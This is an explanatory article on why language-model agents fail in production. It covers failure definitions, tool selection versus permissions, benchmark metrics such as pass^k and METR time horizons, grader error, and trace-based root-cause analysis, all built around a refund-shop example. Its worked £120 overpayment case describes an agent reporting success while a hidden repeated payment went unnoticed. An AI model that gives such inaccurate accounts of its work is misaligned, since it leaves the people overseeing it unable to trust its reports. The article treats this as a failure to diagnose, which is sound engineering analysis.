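# Why language-model agents fail in production, and what tool selection and permissions have to do with it

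## What a production agent is and what counts as its failure

A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model, which produces text in response to text, chooses an action. The program carries out the action through a tool and returns the result to the model, which chooses again. A chatbot can explain how to claim a refund, but an agent can also look up the order and pay the money back. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with teams that run agents, describes one agent that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians and another that helps software engineers sort through outages.

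An agent is in production when real users rely on it for real work or when it acts on live systems. A trial on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, does not count. Pan and colleagues include pilot projects with real users among their "deployed agents", along with systems that others would not call agents. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps and tool use. It calls a system a "workflow" if code fixes the path beforehand. The insurance system follows a fixed sequence of coverage lookup, review of medical necessity and search for risks, and the model makes its own decisions only within each stage. Pan and colleagues count it as an agent, but by Anthropic's definition it is, at least in outline, a workflow. Comparing two failure rates therefore requires knowing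 which kind of system each covers, since a model on a fixed path cannot skip the review.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent has four tools, which are functions the model can ask the surrounding program to run: `find_order`, `read_policy`, `issue_refund` and `send_message`. A customer writes that the kettle in order 4471 arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

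1. The program sends the model the shop's instructions, the customer's message and a definition of each tool.
2. The model returns a structured request to run `find_order` with the number 4471. Nothing has happened in the shop's systems yet. In the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own."
3. The program runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's context, the text that the model receives before it produces its next output: one kettle, £40, delivered nine days ago.
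4. The model asks for `read_policy`. Damaged goods qualify for 30 days, and the customer must confirm before any money moves.
5. The model asks for `send_message` to get that confirmation. The customer agrees, the model requests `issue_refund` with the order number and the amount, and the payment service returns a receipt.
6. The model writes to the customer that the money is on its way. It requests nothing further, and the loop ends.

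Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, trace this cycle of thought, action and observation to ReAct, a 2023 design, and find that most current agents are built on it. Developers usually add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds, so that a stuck agent does not request the same order indefinitely.

A tool's definition is the only information the model has about that tool. It contains a name, a plain-language description and a list of parameters. For `issue_refund`, the description might be "Refunds a delivered order to the original card", and the parameters would be an order number and an amount. If the shop also had a store-credit tool with a nearly identical description, the model would have little basis for distinguishing the two. Anthropic therefore advises developers to state in each definition what separates the tool's job from those of similar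 tools.

The shop's order database, policy pages and payment service each have their own interface, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives them a common one. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, 2026). A program that uses MCP sends a `tools/list` request to a server to get the tool definitions and a `tools/call` request to run one of the tools. In the current edition, released on 28 July, the protocol itself keeps no memory between calls (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs to link one call to the next returns an identifier, which the model must include in the later call. In the refund run, that identifier is the order number, so a model that miscopies it at step 5 requests a refund on somebody else's order.

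To open the order database, the program presents credentials, a key or password that determines what it may read and change there. The agent's permission is what those credentials allow. The program can also log each run. The full record of a run, with its messages, tool calls and results, is called the trace, and it is the first place to look for the reason the kettle's owner never got her £40.

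### Four meanings of failure

People use "failure" for at least four different things that can happen to this agent.

| Meaning | What one counts | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Project failure | Whole agent projects | The shop cancels the agent, never deploys it, or decides that it does not pay |
| Task failure | Runs, each one attempt at one request | A run ends without the right result, or the agent breaks a rule on the way |
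| Component error | Single calls to a model or tool | The order database times out on one lookup |
| Incident | Events with harm or near-harm | The agent refunds a stranger, or a clerk stops the payment just in time |

Component errors are easy to count but can be misread, because they are a normal part of the agent's loop. MCP divides them into protocol errors and tool execution errors. A protocol error means that the request was malformed, which a model can seldom fix. A tool execution error covers a service that is down, a date in the wrong format or a broken business rule. The specification recommends that programs pass tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct the request and try again. Some errors occur because a tool is working correctly. For example, `issue_refund` returns an error when it rejects a claim made after the 30-day limit, which saves the shop from paying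 a refund it does not owe.

To judge whether a run failed its task, someone has to know what the correct outcome was. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built a simulated shop much like this one, with seven tools that change the database, eight that do not, a written policy, and a second language model playing the customer. They count a run as successful if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. They acknowledge that an agent can pass even if it breaks the policy by issuing a return without asking for confirmation, which is why the definition in the table includes a clause about rules. *τ-bench* records the correct final state for every task, but in a live shop someone has to work it out from the policy and the trace.

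An incident is a failure that causes harm, and it can occur even when the agent completes its task. For example, the agent may refund the correct £40 and then paste another customer's address into the closing message. Most task failures are not incidents. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund may write again the next day and get her money. The two counts can also differ because many task failures can belong to one incident. If an outdated policy page leads to 200 wrong refunds, they count as 200 task failures but one incident.

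Project failure is the loosest of the four senses, and it is easy to use the word "failure" this way without noticing. Pan and colleagues remark in their introduction that agent deployments "often fail or underdeliver", referring to whole deployments. Later they define reliability as the probability of failure-free operation over a specified period in a specified environment, where a failure is something that happens while the system runs. Both uses are ordinary, but a figure for cancelled projects becomes misleading when someone repeats it as the share of tasks that agents get wrong.

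The four measures of failure can give very different results. Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 requests in a month. In 150 of them the order database times out, the model asks again, and the second lookup works. In 990 runs the customer gets the right result and the agent follows the policy. In nine it refunds slightly too little, and in one it refunds the wrong person, which takes the shop a week of letters to resolve. At the end of the month the finance department cancels the agent because staff have been checking every refund by hand, so the shop has been paying twice for the same work. An engineer reading the error log would find errors in 15% of runs, while a reviewer checking the outcomes would find that 1% failed. The shop would record one incident, and someone surveying company projects would count the whole project as a failure.

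The opposite can also happen. At a rival shop, no call returns an error and the managers have just renewed the budget, but `read_policy` has been returning last year's policy since the spring, and one in five refunds goes to someone who wasn't entitled to it.

### Tool choice and permission

Unconstrained tool selection means the model can pick any tool at any step. Nothing narrows the tool set, which is all the tools offered to the model at that step, and nothing checks the model's choice. The refund agent works this way. All four tools are available at every step, and the program runs whichever one the model requests, so the model can call `issue_refund` before it has looked at the order.

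This arrangement is the default. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* says that, unless the developer changes the setting, the model decides at each turn whether to call a tool or answer directly. Modular's *Function calling*, a guide to that company's software for running models, lists the same default and two alternatives. The "none" setting forbids tool calls, and "required" forces at least one but doesn't specify which tool. OpenAI's strict mode makes the model's arguments fit the tool's parameter list. It ensures that the refund amount is a number, but not that the amount is correct or that the model chose the right tool.

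A shop can constrain the agent's choice by narrowing the tool set, for instance by withholding `issue_refund` until the agent has found the order and read the policy. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) develops this idea. Each tool gets a short contract that lists what must be true before it runs and what it will change, and the model receives only the tools that the next step requires. The paper calls the opposite "all-tools exposure", which is the nearest research term to unconstrained selection, although it covers only which tools the model receives and not whether anything checks its choice. Developers can also write fixed rules that assign tools to situations. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), a survey, describes this method and notes that somebody has to write and maintain the rules, which takes more work as the number of tools grows.

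The alternative is to leave every tool available to the model and check the calls it chooses. In *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark for tool use under constraints, a validation module checks each step and returns feedback when the model breaks a constraint. The MCP specification recommends that a person be able to refuse a call. It also lets a server respond to a refund call with a request for confirmation, and the program then resends the call with the answer attached. Since the specification's July edition, calls over HTTP carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway between the agent and the server can block `issue_refund` without reading the message body.

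All of this is about tool selection, meaning which tool the model picks. Permissions are what the agent's credentials allow it to do, whichever tool it uses, and either can change without the other.

Consider an agent with a single tool, a shell, which runs any command that one types into it, and an administrator's password. Its choice of tools is close to nil. Its authority extends to the whole machine. Every decision that matters sits in the text of the command, so there is no tool set to narrow, and a gateway that filters by tool name would see the same name on a harmless file listing and on the deletion of the order database. Now give another agent 200 tools, each of which reads one type of record, and credentials that permit reading and nothing else. This agent has endless opportunities to confuse the status of an order with the status of a shipment or a return, and it may well tell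 the customer something false. It cannot issue a refund or delete a row, whatever it picks. (It could still show one customer another's address, so read-only access is no guarantee against incidents.)

In *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers, names excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy as separate root causes of damaging actions. The category ranks third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Excessive functionality means tools or functions that the job does not require. This is similar to unconstrained selection but not the same, since the refund agent needs all four of its tools, yet `issue_refund` should not be visible at step 1. OWASP's example of excessive permissions is a tool for reading data that connects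 to the database under an identity that can also update, insert and delete. A developer who reviewed only the list of tools would miss the problem, because the tool appears only to read data.

The distinction matters for finding the cause of a failure. Suppose a customer writes order number 4471 and the model requests 4417. The model has chosen the right tool but passed the wrong argument. If the program connects under an account that can open every customer's orders, the database returns another customer's order and the run continues. If the connection carries only this customer's authorization, the database returns an error and the model can try again. The model makes the same mistake in both cases, but the result depends on the permissions. OWASP therefore recommends that the downstream system, not the model, decide whether an action is allowed.

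Suppose the shop adds a fifth tool, `issue_credit`, and the model picks `issue_refund` for a customer who is entitled only to store credit under the policy. The credentials have to allow refunds because issuing them is the agent's job. A cap on the refund amount would limit the loss, but only a narrower tool set or a check on the model's choice of tool would have prevented the mistake.

In practice, cutting permissions can also shorten the tool set, because an MCP server may list only the tools that the caller's authorization covers. But hiding `issue_refund` from the model does not change the credentials, so any other tool that uses them, especially a shell, may still reach the payment service.

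### The questions to answer

Somebody who has to explain why a deployed agent failed, or to judge another person's explanation, should in the end be able to answer these questions:

- Which meaning of failure does a claim use, and does it count projects, runs, calls or events?
- Did anyone measure the figure on deployed agents, or does it come from a benchmark, a press report, a forecast or a chain of repetitions?
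- At which step did the run go wrong, and would it have succeeded if that step had gone differently?
- Did a tool fail while the agent reported success?
- Would a narrower tool set or a check on the model's pick have prevented the failure, or would narrower permissions have done it?
- Is unconstrained tool selection a main cause of failures in production?

Answering yes to the last question would require evidence of failed runs in which the model picked the wrong tool, was free to do so, and would have succeeded with the right one. A count of agents that have many tools and fail often would not be enough.

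## Measuring how often an agent fails

To measure how often the refund agent fails, evaluators have to decide what to count, what qualifies as success, who judges it, which requests to include, and how many times to try each one. They also have to decide how much worse it is to refund the wrong person than to underpay a customer by £2. Any of these decisions can change the measured failure rate more than switching to a better model would.

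### Calls, runs, users and projects

Monitoring software counts calls, because each call returns a status code, while reviewers count runs. Customers remember all their dealings with the shop, so a low failure rate per run can still affect many of them. If 1% of runs fail at random and each trade customer makes 20 requests a year, about 18% of those customers (1 − 0.99^20) will experience at least one failure that year. Surveys of failed pilots count projects, and their results can't be converted into a failure rate per run.

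People try to estimate how often a whole run succeeds from how often each step does. If an agent needs 20 steps to finish a task and gets each one right 95% of the time, the run succeeds with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. This calculation assumes that a single wrong step ruins the run and that steps succeed or fail independently. Neither assumption holds for an actual agent, so the estimate is probably too low.

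One wrong step does not have to ruin the run, because the loop returns each result to the model. When `find_order` finds no matching order, the model can reread the customer's message and try again. If 5% of steps are wrong and the agent repairs four out of five of them, only 1% of steps do lasting damage, and a 20-step run succeeds 0.99^20 of the time, or 82%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of recovery by injecting timeouts, error responses and similar faults with a probability of 20%. Most models finished nearly as many tasks as before. If one call in five failed and every failure were fatal, a run of ten calls would succeed only 11% of the time. But a timeout is easier to notice than a refund of the wrong amount, which produces a normal receipt, and the experiment does not show how often agents repair mistakes of that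 kind.

Steps are not independent either. A model that misreads the request at step 1 may get the next six steps wrong for the same reason. Clustered errors spoil fewer runs than the same number spread evenly, which also pushes the success rate above 36%.

### The rule for success and the grader

*τ-bench* scores each run in its simulated shop as 1 or 0, so an agent that completes four of a customer's five requests scores the same as one that does nothing. A looser rule would raise the success rate for the same runs, while a rule that also covers the quality of the work usually lowers it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluation group METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when it scores their work as a whole instead of by an automatic check.

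Automatic checks can also pass work that should fail. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. An apparent success rate of 50% on such tasks would then be 42% or less.

The answer key may be wrong too. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed runs by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and traced four of them to typos or ambiguities in the simulated customer's instructions. Researchers later found errors in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks. Some keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids it to cancel, according to *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a page on the Princeton group's results site, and some tasks involved dates already in the past. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped those 24 tasks, accuracy rose for all the models.

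Many teams use a second language model as the grader, because people are slow and do not always agree with one another. *VitaBench* (2025), another benchmark with simulated customers, reports 95% accuracy for its model-based grader. That is adequate when agents fail often and poor when they fail rarely, as a short formula shows. Let *p* be the true failure rate, *m* the share of failures that the grader misses, and *f* the share of successes that it wrongly marks as failures. Then:

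observed failure rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

If *m* and *f* are both 5%, an agent that truly fails 40% of the time appears to fail 41% of the time, which is close enough. But an agent that truly fails 1% of the time appears to fail 5.9% of the time, and about five in six of its reported failures are really successes.

A team that knows *m* and *f* can calculate the true failure rate with p = (observed − f)/(1 − m − f). It can estimate *m* and *f* by having people check a sample of the runs that the grader passed and a sample of those it failed. When failures are rare, though, a small error in *f* can change the result a lot. If *f* is 4% rather than 5%, the same observed rate of 5.9% implies a true rate of 2.1%, about twice as high.

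### The sample of tasks

GPT-4o completed 61.2% of the retail tasks in *τ-bench* but 35.2% of the airline tasks, which had more complicated rules. More recently, Anthropic's Fable 5 passed 83.8% of the tasks in version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, and 33.8% of those in version 3.0. METR's task suite has only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours of human work. METR (2026) treats the choice of tasks as a more important source of uncertainty than the choice of statistical method.

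Sometimes an agent has access to test tasks before it is tested. In December 2025, Princeton dropped one agent from its older leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, because the agent's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test.

An agent's failure rate in production depends on the mix of requests customers send. Suppose 80% of requests to a shop's agent are questions about delivery, which it gets right 99% of the time, and 20% are refunds, which it gets right 85% of the time. It fails on 3.8% of requests. In January people return their Christmas presents, refunds rise to 40% of requests, and the failure rate rises to 6.6%, although the agent hasn't changed. A test set with equal numbers of both kinds would show 8%. Each rate is correct for its own mix of requests, and a team that records the type of each request can convert one rate into another.

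### The number of repeats

An agent may succeed at a task on Monday and fail at the same task on Tuesday, so one run per task cannot show whether it is dependable. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for this purpose. It is the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of *k* independent runs, averaged over tasks. To estimate it, run a task *n* times and count the successes, *c*:

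pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*, so the fraction is the share of those choices in which every run succeeded. With 8 successes in 10 runs and *k* = 4, it is 70/210, or 33%. Raising the observed 80% to the fourth power gives 41%. That estimate is too high on average, because overestimating the success rate raises its fourth power by more than an equal underestimate lowers it. One has to calculate the fraction for each task and then average the results.

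The similar-looking pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. In the example only two runs failed, so any four runs include a success and pass@4 is 100%. This measure suits a programmer who can generate four versions of some code, test them and keep one that works, but the kettle's owner needs the refund to be right the first time. Pass@k can also hide large differences among models. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) cites APIFlow-Bench, on which scores for success in all five runs span 44 percentage points and scores for the best of five span only 7.

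In the original *τ-bench* experiments of 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 60% of the retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8, the average chance of succeeding at a task in all eight runs, was below 25%. The drop is smaller than it would be if every task had the same 60% chance of success, which would give a pass^8 of 0.6^8, or 1.7%. If the agent always succeeded at 60% of the tasks and never at the others, pass^8 would be 60%. The measured value lies between the two, so the agent must fail more often at some tasks than at others. For example, the figures would roughly fit an agent that always succeeds at a quarter of the tasks and succeeds slightly less than half the time at the rest.

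METR found a similar pattern in GPT-5. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a shop's agent reliably fails at exchanges that involve two orders, the shop can give those requests to a clerk, which it couldn't do if the failures were random.

By 2026 the original test had become much easier for the best models. In August, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail*, a leaderboard that collects published scores. The same model led LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a leaderboard for a successor test in which the simulated customer also uses tools. According to *SEATauBench* (2026), a third generation, *τ³-bench*, adds banking tasks and voice. In June, LLM Stats' *TAU3-Bench* listed only four scores for it, all self-reported.

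These single-run scores limit pass^8 to a range, shown in the fourth column of the table. The top of the range is the single-run rate, which pass^8 equals if the agent always succeeds or always fails at each task. The bottom is that rate to the eighth power, which pass^8 equals if all tasks are equally hard.

| Test | Model | Success on one run | Possible pass^8 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *τ-bench* retail, 2024 | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 2% to 61% (measured: under 25%) | Yao and colleagues |
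| *τ-bench* retail, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 51% to 92% | AnotherWrapper |
| *τ²-bench* telecom | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 95% to 99% | LLM Stats |
| *τ³-bench* | MiMo-V2.5-Pro (Xiaomi) | 72.9% | 8% to 73% | LLM Stats |

An agent that scores 91.9% on retail may therefore complete only half of the tasks correctly eight times in a row. Scores also depend on the test set-up. Steel.dev lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 70.2%, with a particular simulated customer and GPT-5.2 as the judge, while AnotherWrapper lists the same model at 88.9% on retail. The two leaderboards may differ in tasks, simulated customer and judge, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of them.

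The number of repeats also determines how much a clean record proves. Suppose the shop tests its agent 100 times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% when *p* is 2.95%. The shop can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3%. After n runs without a failure, the upper bound is approximately 3/n, so the shop would need about 3,000 such runs to show that fewer than one in 1,000 fails.

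The bound assumes that the runs are independent draws from the requests the shop cares about. Running ten hand-picked test cases ten times each also gives 100 runs, but they reveal little about other kinds of request. The same problem affects the corrected airline test, which has 26 tasks, or 130 runs if each is repeated five times. For an agent that scores 80%, the 95% margin would be about 7 points either way if all the runs were independent. If each task either always succeeds or always fails, the repeats add no information and the margin is about 15 points. A five-point gap between two agents on this test is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

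### How far the success bar moves a result

METR reports its results as task lengths. It pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. For each AI agent, it then fits a curve relating this human time to the agent's probability of success. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those probabilities. Both come from the same runs, so any difference between them is due to the required success rate.

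Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence to constrain the upper end. In *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the whole method, Witkin points out that the 80% horizons are far shorter than the 50% horizons but have grown at a similar rate. Metavert infers from the similar trends that the 50% horizons remain a roughly constant multiple of the 80% horizons, so the gap is not closing.

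The size of the multiple depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at the 50% horizon and 4 to 1 at the 80% horizon. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of task length halves the odds. The 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of three hours. If each doubling cuts the odds by only a third, its 80% horizon is 67 minutes. So a reader who needs an agent to succeed four times out of five might be able to rely on one that "can do 12-hour tasks" only for tasks of about one to three hours.

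Most shops would want an agent to get more than four out of five refunds right. At 99% the odds of success are 99 to 1, and by my calculation the horizon on the steeper of the two curves drops to about seven minutes. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon because, it says, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the answer. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. He found that tasks hardly get harder for AI systems between about 2 and 30 minutes. My seven-minute figure falls in that range, where the usual curve fits worst.

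In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. In one task, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

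### Weighing severity

A failure rate treats every failure alike. Rabanser and colleagues instead multiply how often an agent breaks a rule by how bad the violations are:

risk = (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

A language model reads the trace and rates each violation. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. If a task has several violations, only the worst counts. The safety score is 1 minus the risk.

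In the shop's month of 1,000 requests, nine failures were small underpayments and one was a refund to the wrong person. The average severity is (9 × 0.25 + 1)/10, or 0.325, and the safety score is 0.9968. If all ten failures had been small underpayments, the score would have been 0.9975. The refund to the wrong person led to a week of letters, but it lowered the score by less than 0.001 compared with another small underpayment.

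The weights are partly responsible, since they count the worst possible violation as only four times as bad as a trivial one, and averaging is responsible for the rest. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agent failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so a small sample will often contain no catastrophic ones. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason. A shop could do better by recording the cost of each failure in pounds and reporting the worst cases separately.

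### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton studied whether agents had become more reliable as they became more capable. Their preprint covered 14 models, and in their summary, *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, they described the reliability gains over nearly two years as modest. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning covers 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

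The researchers used the 26 corrected airline tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and working with files. They ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, injected faults, changed the format of the tools' inputs and outputs, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was. They calculated twelve metrics from the results. The overall reliability score is the average of three groups of metrics: consistency between runs, robustness to changes, and predictability, or whether the agent's confidence matches its results.

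Over 24 months of model releases, reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. Most models handled faults and format changes well. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run a different search. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

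This is not evidence that agents fail as often as they did two years ago. The consistency of outcomes on a task is (2p − 1)^2, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that fails all five of its runs therefore scores 1, the same as an agent that succeeds in all five, while three successes out of five score 0.04. AI Productivity, reporting figures from before the group corrected its consistency calculation, gives GPT-4 Turbo 20% accuracy and 75.7% reliability on GAIA, against 71.5% and 81.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. The newer model completed more than three times as many tasks, but its reliability score was only about six points higher. Improvements in robustness can also raise the average only slightly, because most models already score near the maximum on two of its three parts.

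*Agent: GPT-5.5*, on the group's results site, has since reported 62.8% accuracy and 0.79 reliability for that model on one of the two benchmarks, and 79.5% accuracy and 0.89 reliability on the other.

The findings on confidence may be the most useful to someone running an agent. The researchers paired every successful run with every failed one and measured how often the agent had been more confident about the success. Random confidence scores would give 0.5. On the airline tasks, values in an earlier table of 13 agents range from 0.42 to 0.75, with five agents below 0.5. If a shop used one of those five and sent a clerk only the refunds the agent was unsure about, it would do no better than if it picked refunds at random.

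The study covers two benchmarks, uses one surrounding program for each, and relies on a language model to judge safety. Its authors acknowledge these limits. Other programs around the same models might give different results.

### From a benchmark rate to a production rate

A benchmark rate is measured with a particular set of tasks, tools, users and graders, and all of these usually differ in production. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while real work often depends on earlier conversations or on things only colleagues know. Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences, which includes the lack of other agents to deal with and the mild consequences of most mistakes in its tasks. Production agents also have to handle databases that move, interfaces that change, and customers who leave out the order number.

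The bias can go either way. A live agent may do better than its benchmark score because most customers ask easy questions, or because a clerk corrects its mistakes before they reach anyone. It may do worse because real work is messier than the benchmark's tasks. Naam argues for the second possibility in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's internal data. He says the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could handle at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. Research at an AI company is very different from customer service, so his comparison is weak evidence about refunds, but it does show why a company should measure its own agent.

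To do that, a team would need to log at least the following:

- the full trace of every run, with the versions of the model, instructions and tool definitions, so that a change in the rate can be matched to a change in the system;
- the type of request, so that the team can adjust for a January full of returns;
- the correct outcome and the actual outcome for a random sample of runs, including runs that nobody complained about;
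- any broken rule, and what it cost;
- the time, money and number of calls each run took;
- what happened afterwards, such as a second message from the customer or a refund that staff had to reverse.

If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen runs and find six failures, the estimated failure rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%. The team cannot measure pass^k from live traffic, because each customer makes a request only once. To estimate it, the team can replay about 50 past requests ten times each against a copy of the database and apply the estimator.

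Random samples also tend to miss rare disasters. If one run in 10,000 empties a customer's account, a sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including such a run. The shop would have to check every large refund, whatever the agent's average failure rate.

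## Finding the cause of a failed run

The shop can learn from a failure rate how often its agent fails, but to learn what to repair, somebody has to examine individual failed runs. That person reads the trace, finds the earliest step that made failure likely, names the failure mode (a recurring way of failing), and then tests the suspected cause by changing it and running the agent again. The test is necessary because the name describes only what happened, not why. An agent that "repeated a step" may have done so because a tool was down, its instructions were vague, or the model lost track of what it had done.

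### From the trace to a tested cause

Suppose the shop owes a customer £40 and pays her £120. The trace contains three calls to `issue_refund`. The first two timed out and the third returned a receipt for £40, after which the agent wrote that the refund was on its way. A reviewer who reads only the trace will probably conclude that the agent coped well with a slow service. The payment service's records show that it paid all three times but answered the first two calls too late.

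Error messages are a poor way to choose which runs to read. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide a task. About 75% of the failures raised no error. The output looked plausible but was incomplete or false, and these failures were found only when somebody inspected it.

Next the reviewer looks for the step where the run went wrong. In *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 536 failed multi-agent runs, annotators chose the earliest correctable error that led to the failure, even if the same mistake was repeated later. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), a study of 142 failed single-agent runs, excludes errors that the agent corrects without affecting the outcome. If the refund agent had first looked up order 4417, received "no such order" and tried again with 4471, the wrong order number would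 be the earliest mistake in the trace but not the reason for the overpayment.

In the £120 run, the earliest possible cause is the late reply, or perhaps the model's decision to ask again without checking whether the money had gone out. A team that can restart the agent from any point can test a suspect step by starting ten runs from the state just before it and ten from the state just after it. If nine of the first ten succeed but only two of the second ten do, the run went wrong mainly at that step.

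Naming the failure mode lets the team count similar runs. The more specific the names, the more traces the team needs to read to find every kind of failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs into six broad groups, 11 narrower ones and 26 specific labels. Samples of 50 traces contained all the broad and narrower groups but on average only 81% of the specific labels, and samples of 500 still missed about 5% of the labels. Misreading a tool result was among the labels that took the most traces to find. Fifty failed runs may well be enough to show a team its main kinds of failure, but not the rare ones.

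The last step is the test, and simply running the task again is a poor one. Luan and colleagues ran 200 web tasks through three multi-agent frameworks, and 536 of the 600 runs failed. When they restarted the failed tasks from scratch, the same failure came back 68% of the time. Up to three fresh starts turned 6.9% of the failures into successes without any repairs. They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of the 54 failed at least once. The model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, was zero throughout.

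An agent can even pass a rerun for a bad reason. In one task, the agent had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The web pages it retrieved did not contain the observations it needed. On a rerun it answered 30%, which is correct under the benchmark, but acknowledged that it had relied on general historical patterns.

Luan and colleagues built a replay tool that records every model response and tool result. It restarts a run, returns the recorded results up to a chosen step, and lets the agent continue live from there. Because the history before that step is the same, a different ending must come from a change made at that step or from chance afterwards. Replay reproduced the original failure in 81% of attempts. When the researchers added a repair instruction at a step that showed symptoms of trouble, a single attempt rescued 20% of the failed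 runs. Intervening at a random step, without evidence of symptoms, rescued 3.7%. The more successful method also matched its advice to the symptom, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the choice of step and how much from the advice.

For the shop, this means replaying a failed run several times with the change and the same number of times without it. The shop also has to restore any external systems the run changed. A recorded receipt reproduces the model's input but does not put £40 back into the shop's account, so the replays need a copy of the order database and a simulated payment service.

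### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Even after a careful test, people can disagree about which cause was the real one. A scheme from a study of postmortems (the reports engineers write after incidents) makes the disagreement easier to settle by separating three kinds of cause. The trigger set off the failure, the amplifier spread it or made it worse, and the concealer hid it.

The payment service's late reply triggered the failure in the £120 run. The model then repeated its request, and the service treated each request as a new refund, which amplified the problem. The final receipt concealed it by showing a correct payment of £40, which led the agent to report success.

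Each part calls for a different repair. The shop probably cannot make the payment service faster, but it can attach the same identifier to every attempt at one refund, so that the service ignores the repeats and late replies do no harm. It can also compare payments with orders every night, which would not have prevented the overpayment but would have revealed it by the next morning. An engineer who had room for only one "root cause" on the form would likely have written "timeout" and left the amplifier in place to cause the same problem the next time the service slowed down.

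Some failures are not concealed, as when the agent refuses a valid refund and the customer complains at once. At the rival shop, most of the damage happened because the mistake stayed hidden. The tool returned last year's policy page without an error, and nobody checked it for months.

### An invented example in which the causes add up to 125%

Suppose the shop replays 20 difficult requests against a copy of its database, and the agent fails on 12. The team suspects that the agent has too many similar tools and that the policy text is out of date. It tests a fix for each problem separately, then both fixes together. All the numbers are invented.

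| Set-up | Failed runs out of 20 | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|
| Full tool set, old policy text | 12 | |
| Smaller tool set, old policy text | 5 | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Full tool set, corrected policy text | 4 | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Smaller tool set, corrected policy text | 1 | 11 of 12 (92%) |

One engineer reports that the tool set causes 58% of failures, and another reports that the policy text causes 67%. These figures add up to 125%, even though both engineers did the arithmetic correctly.

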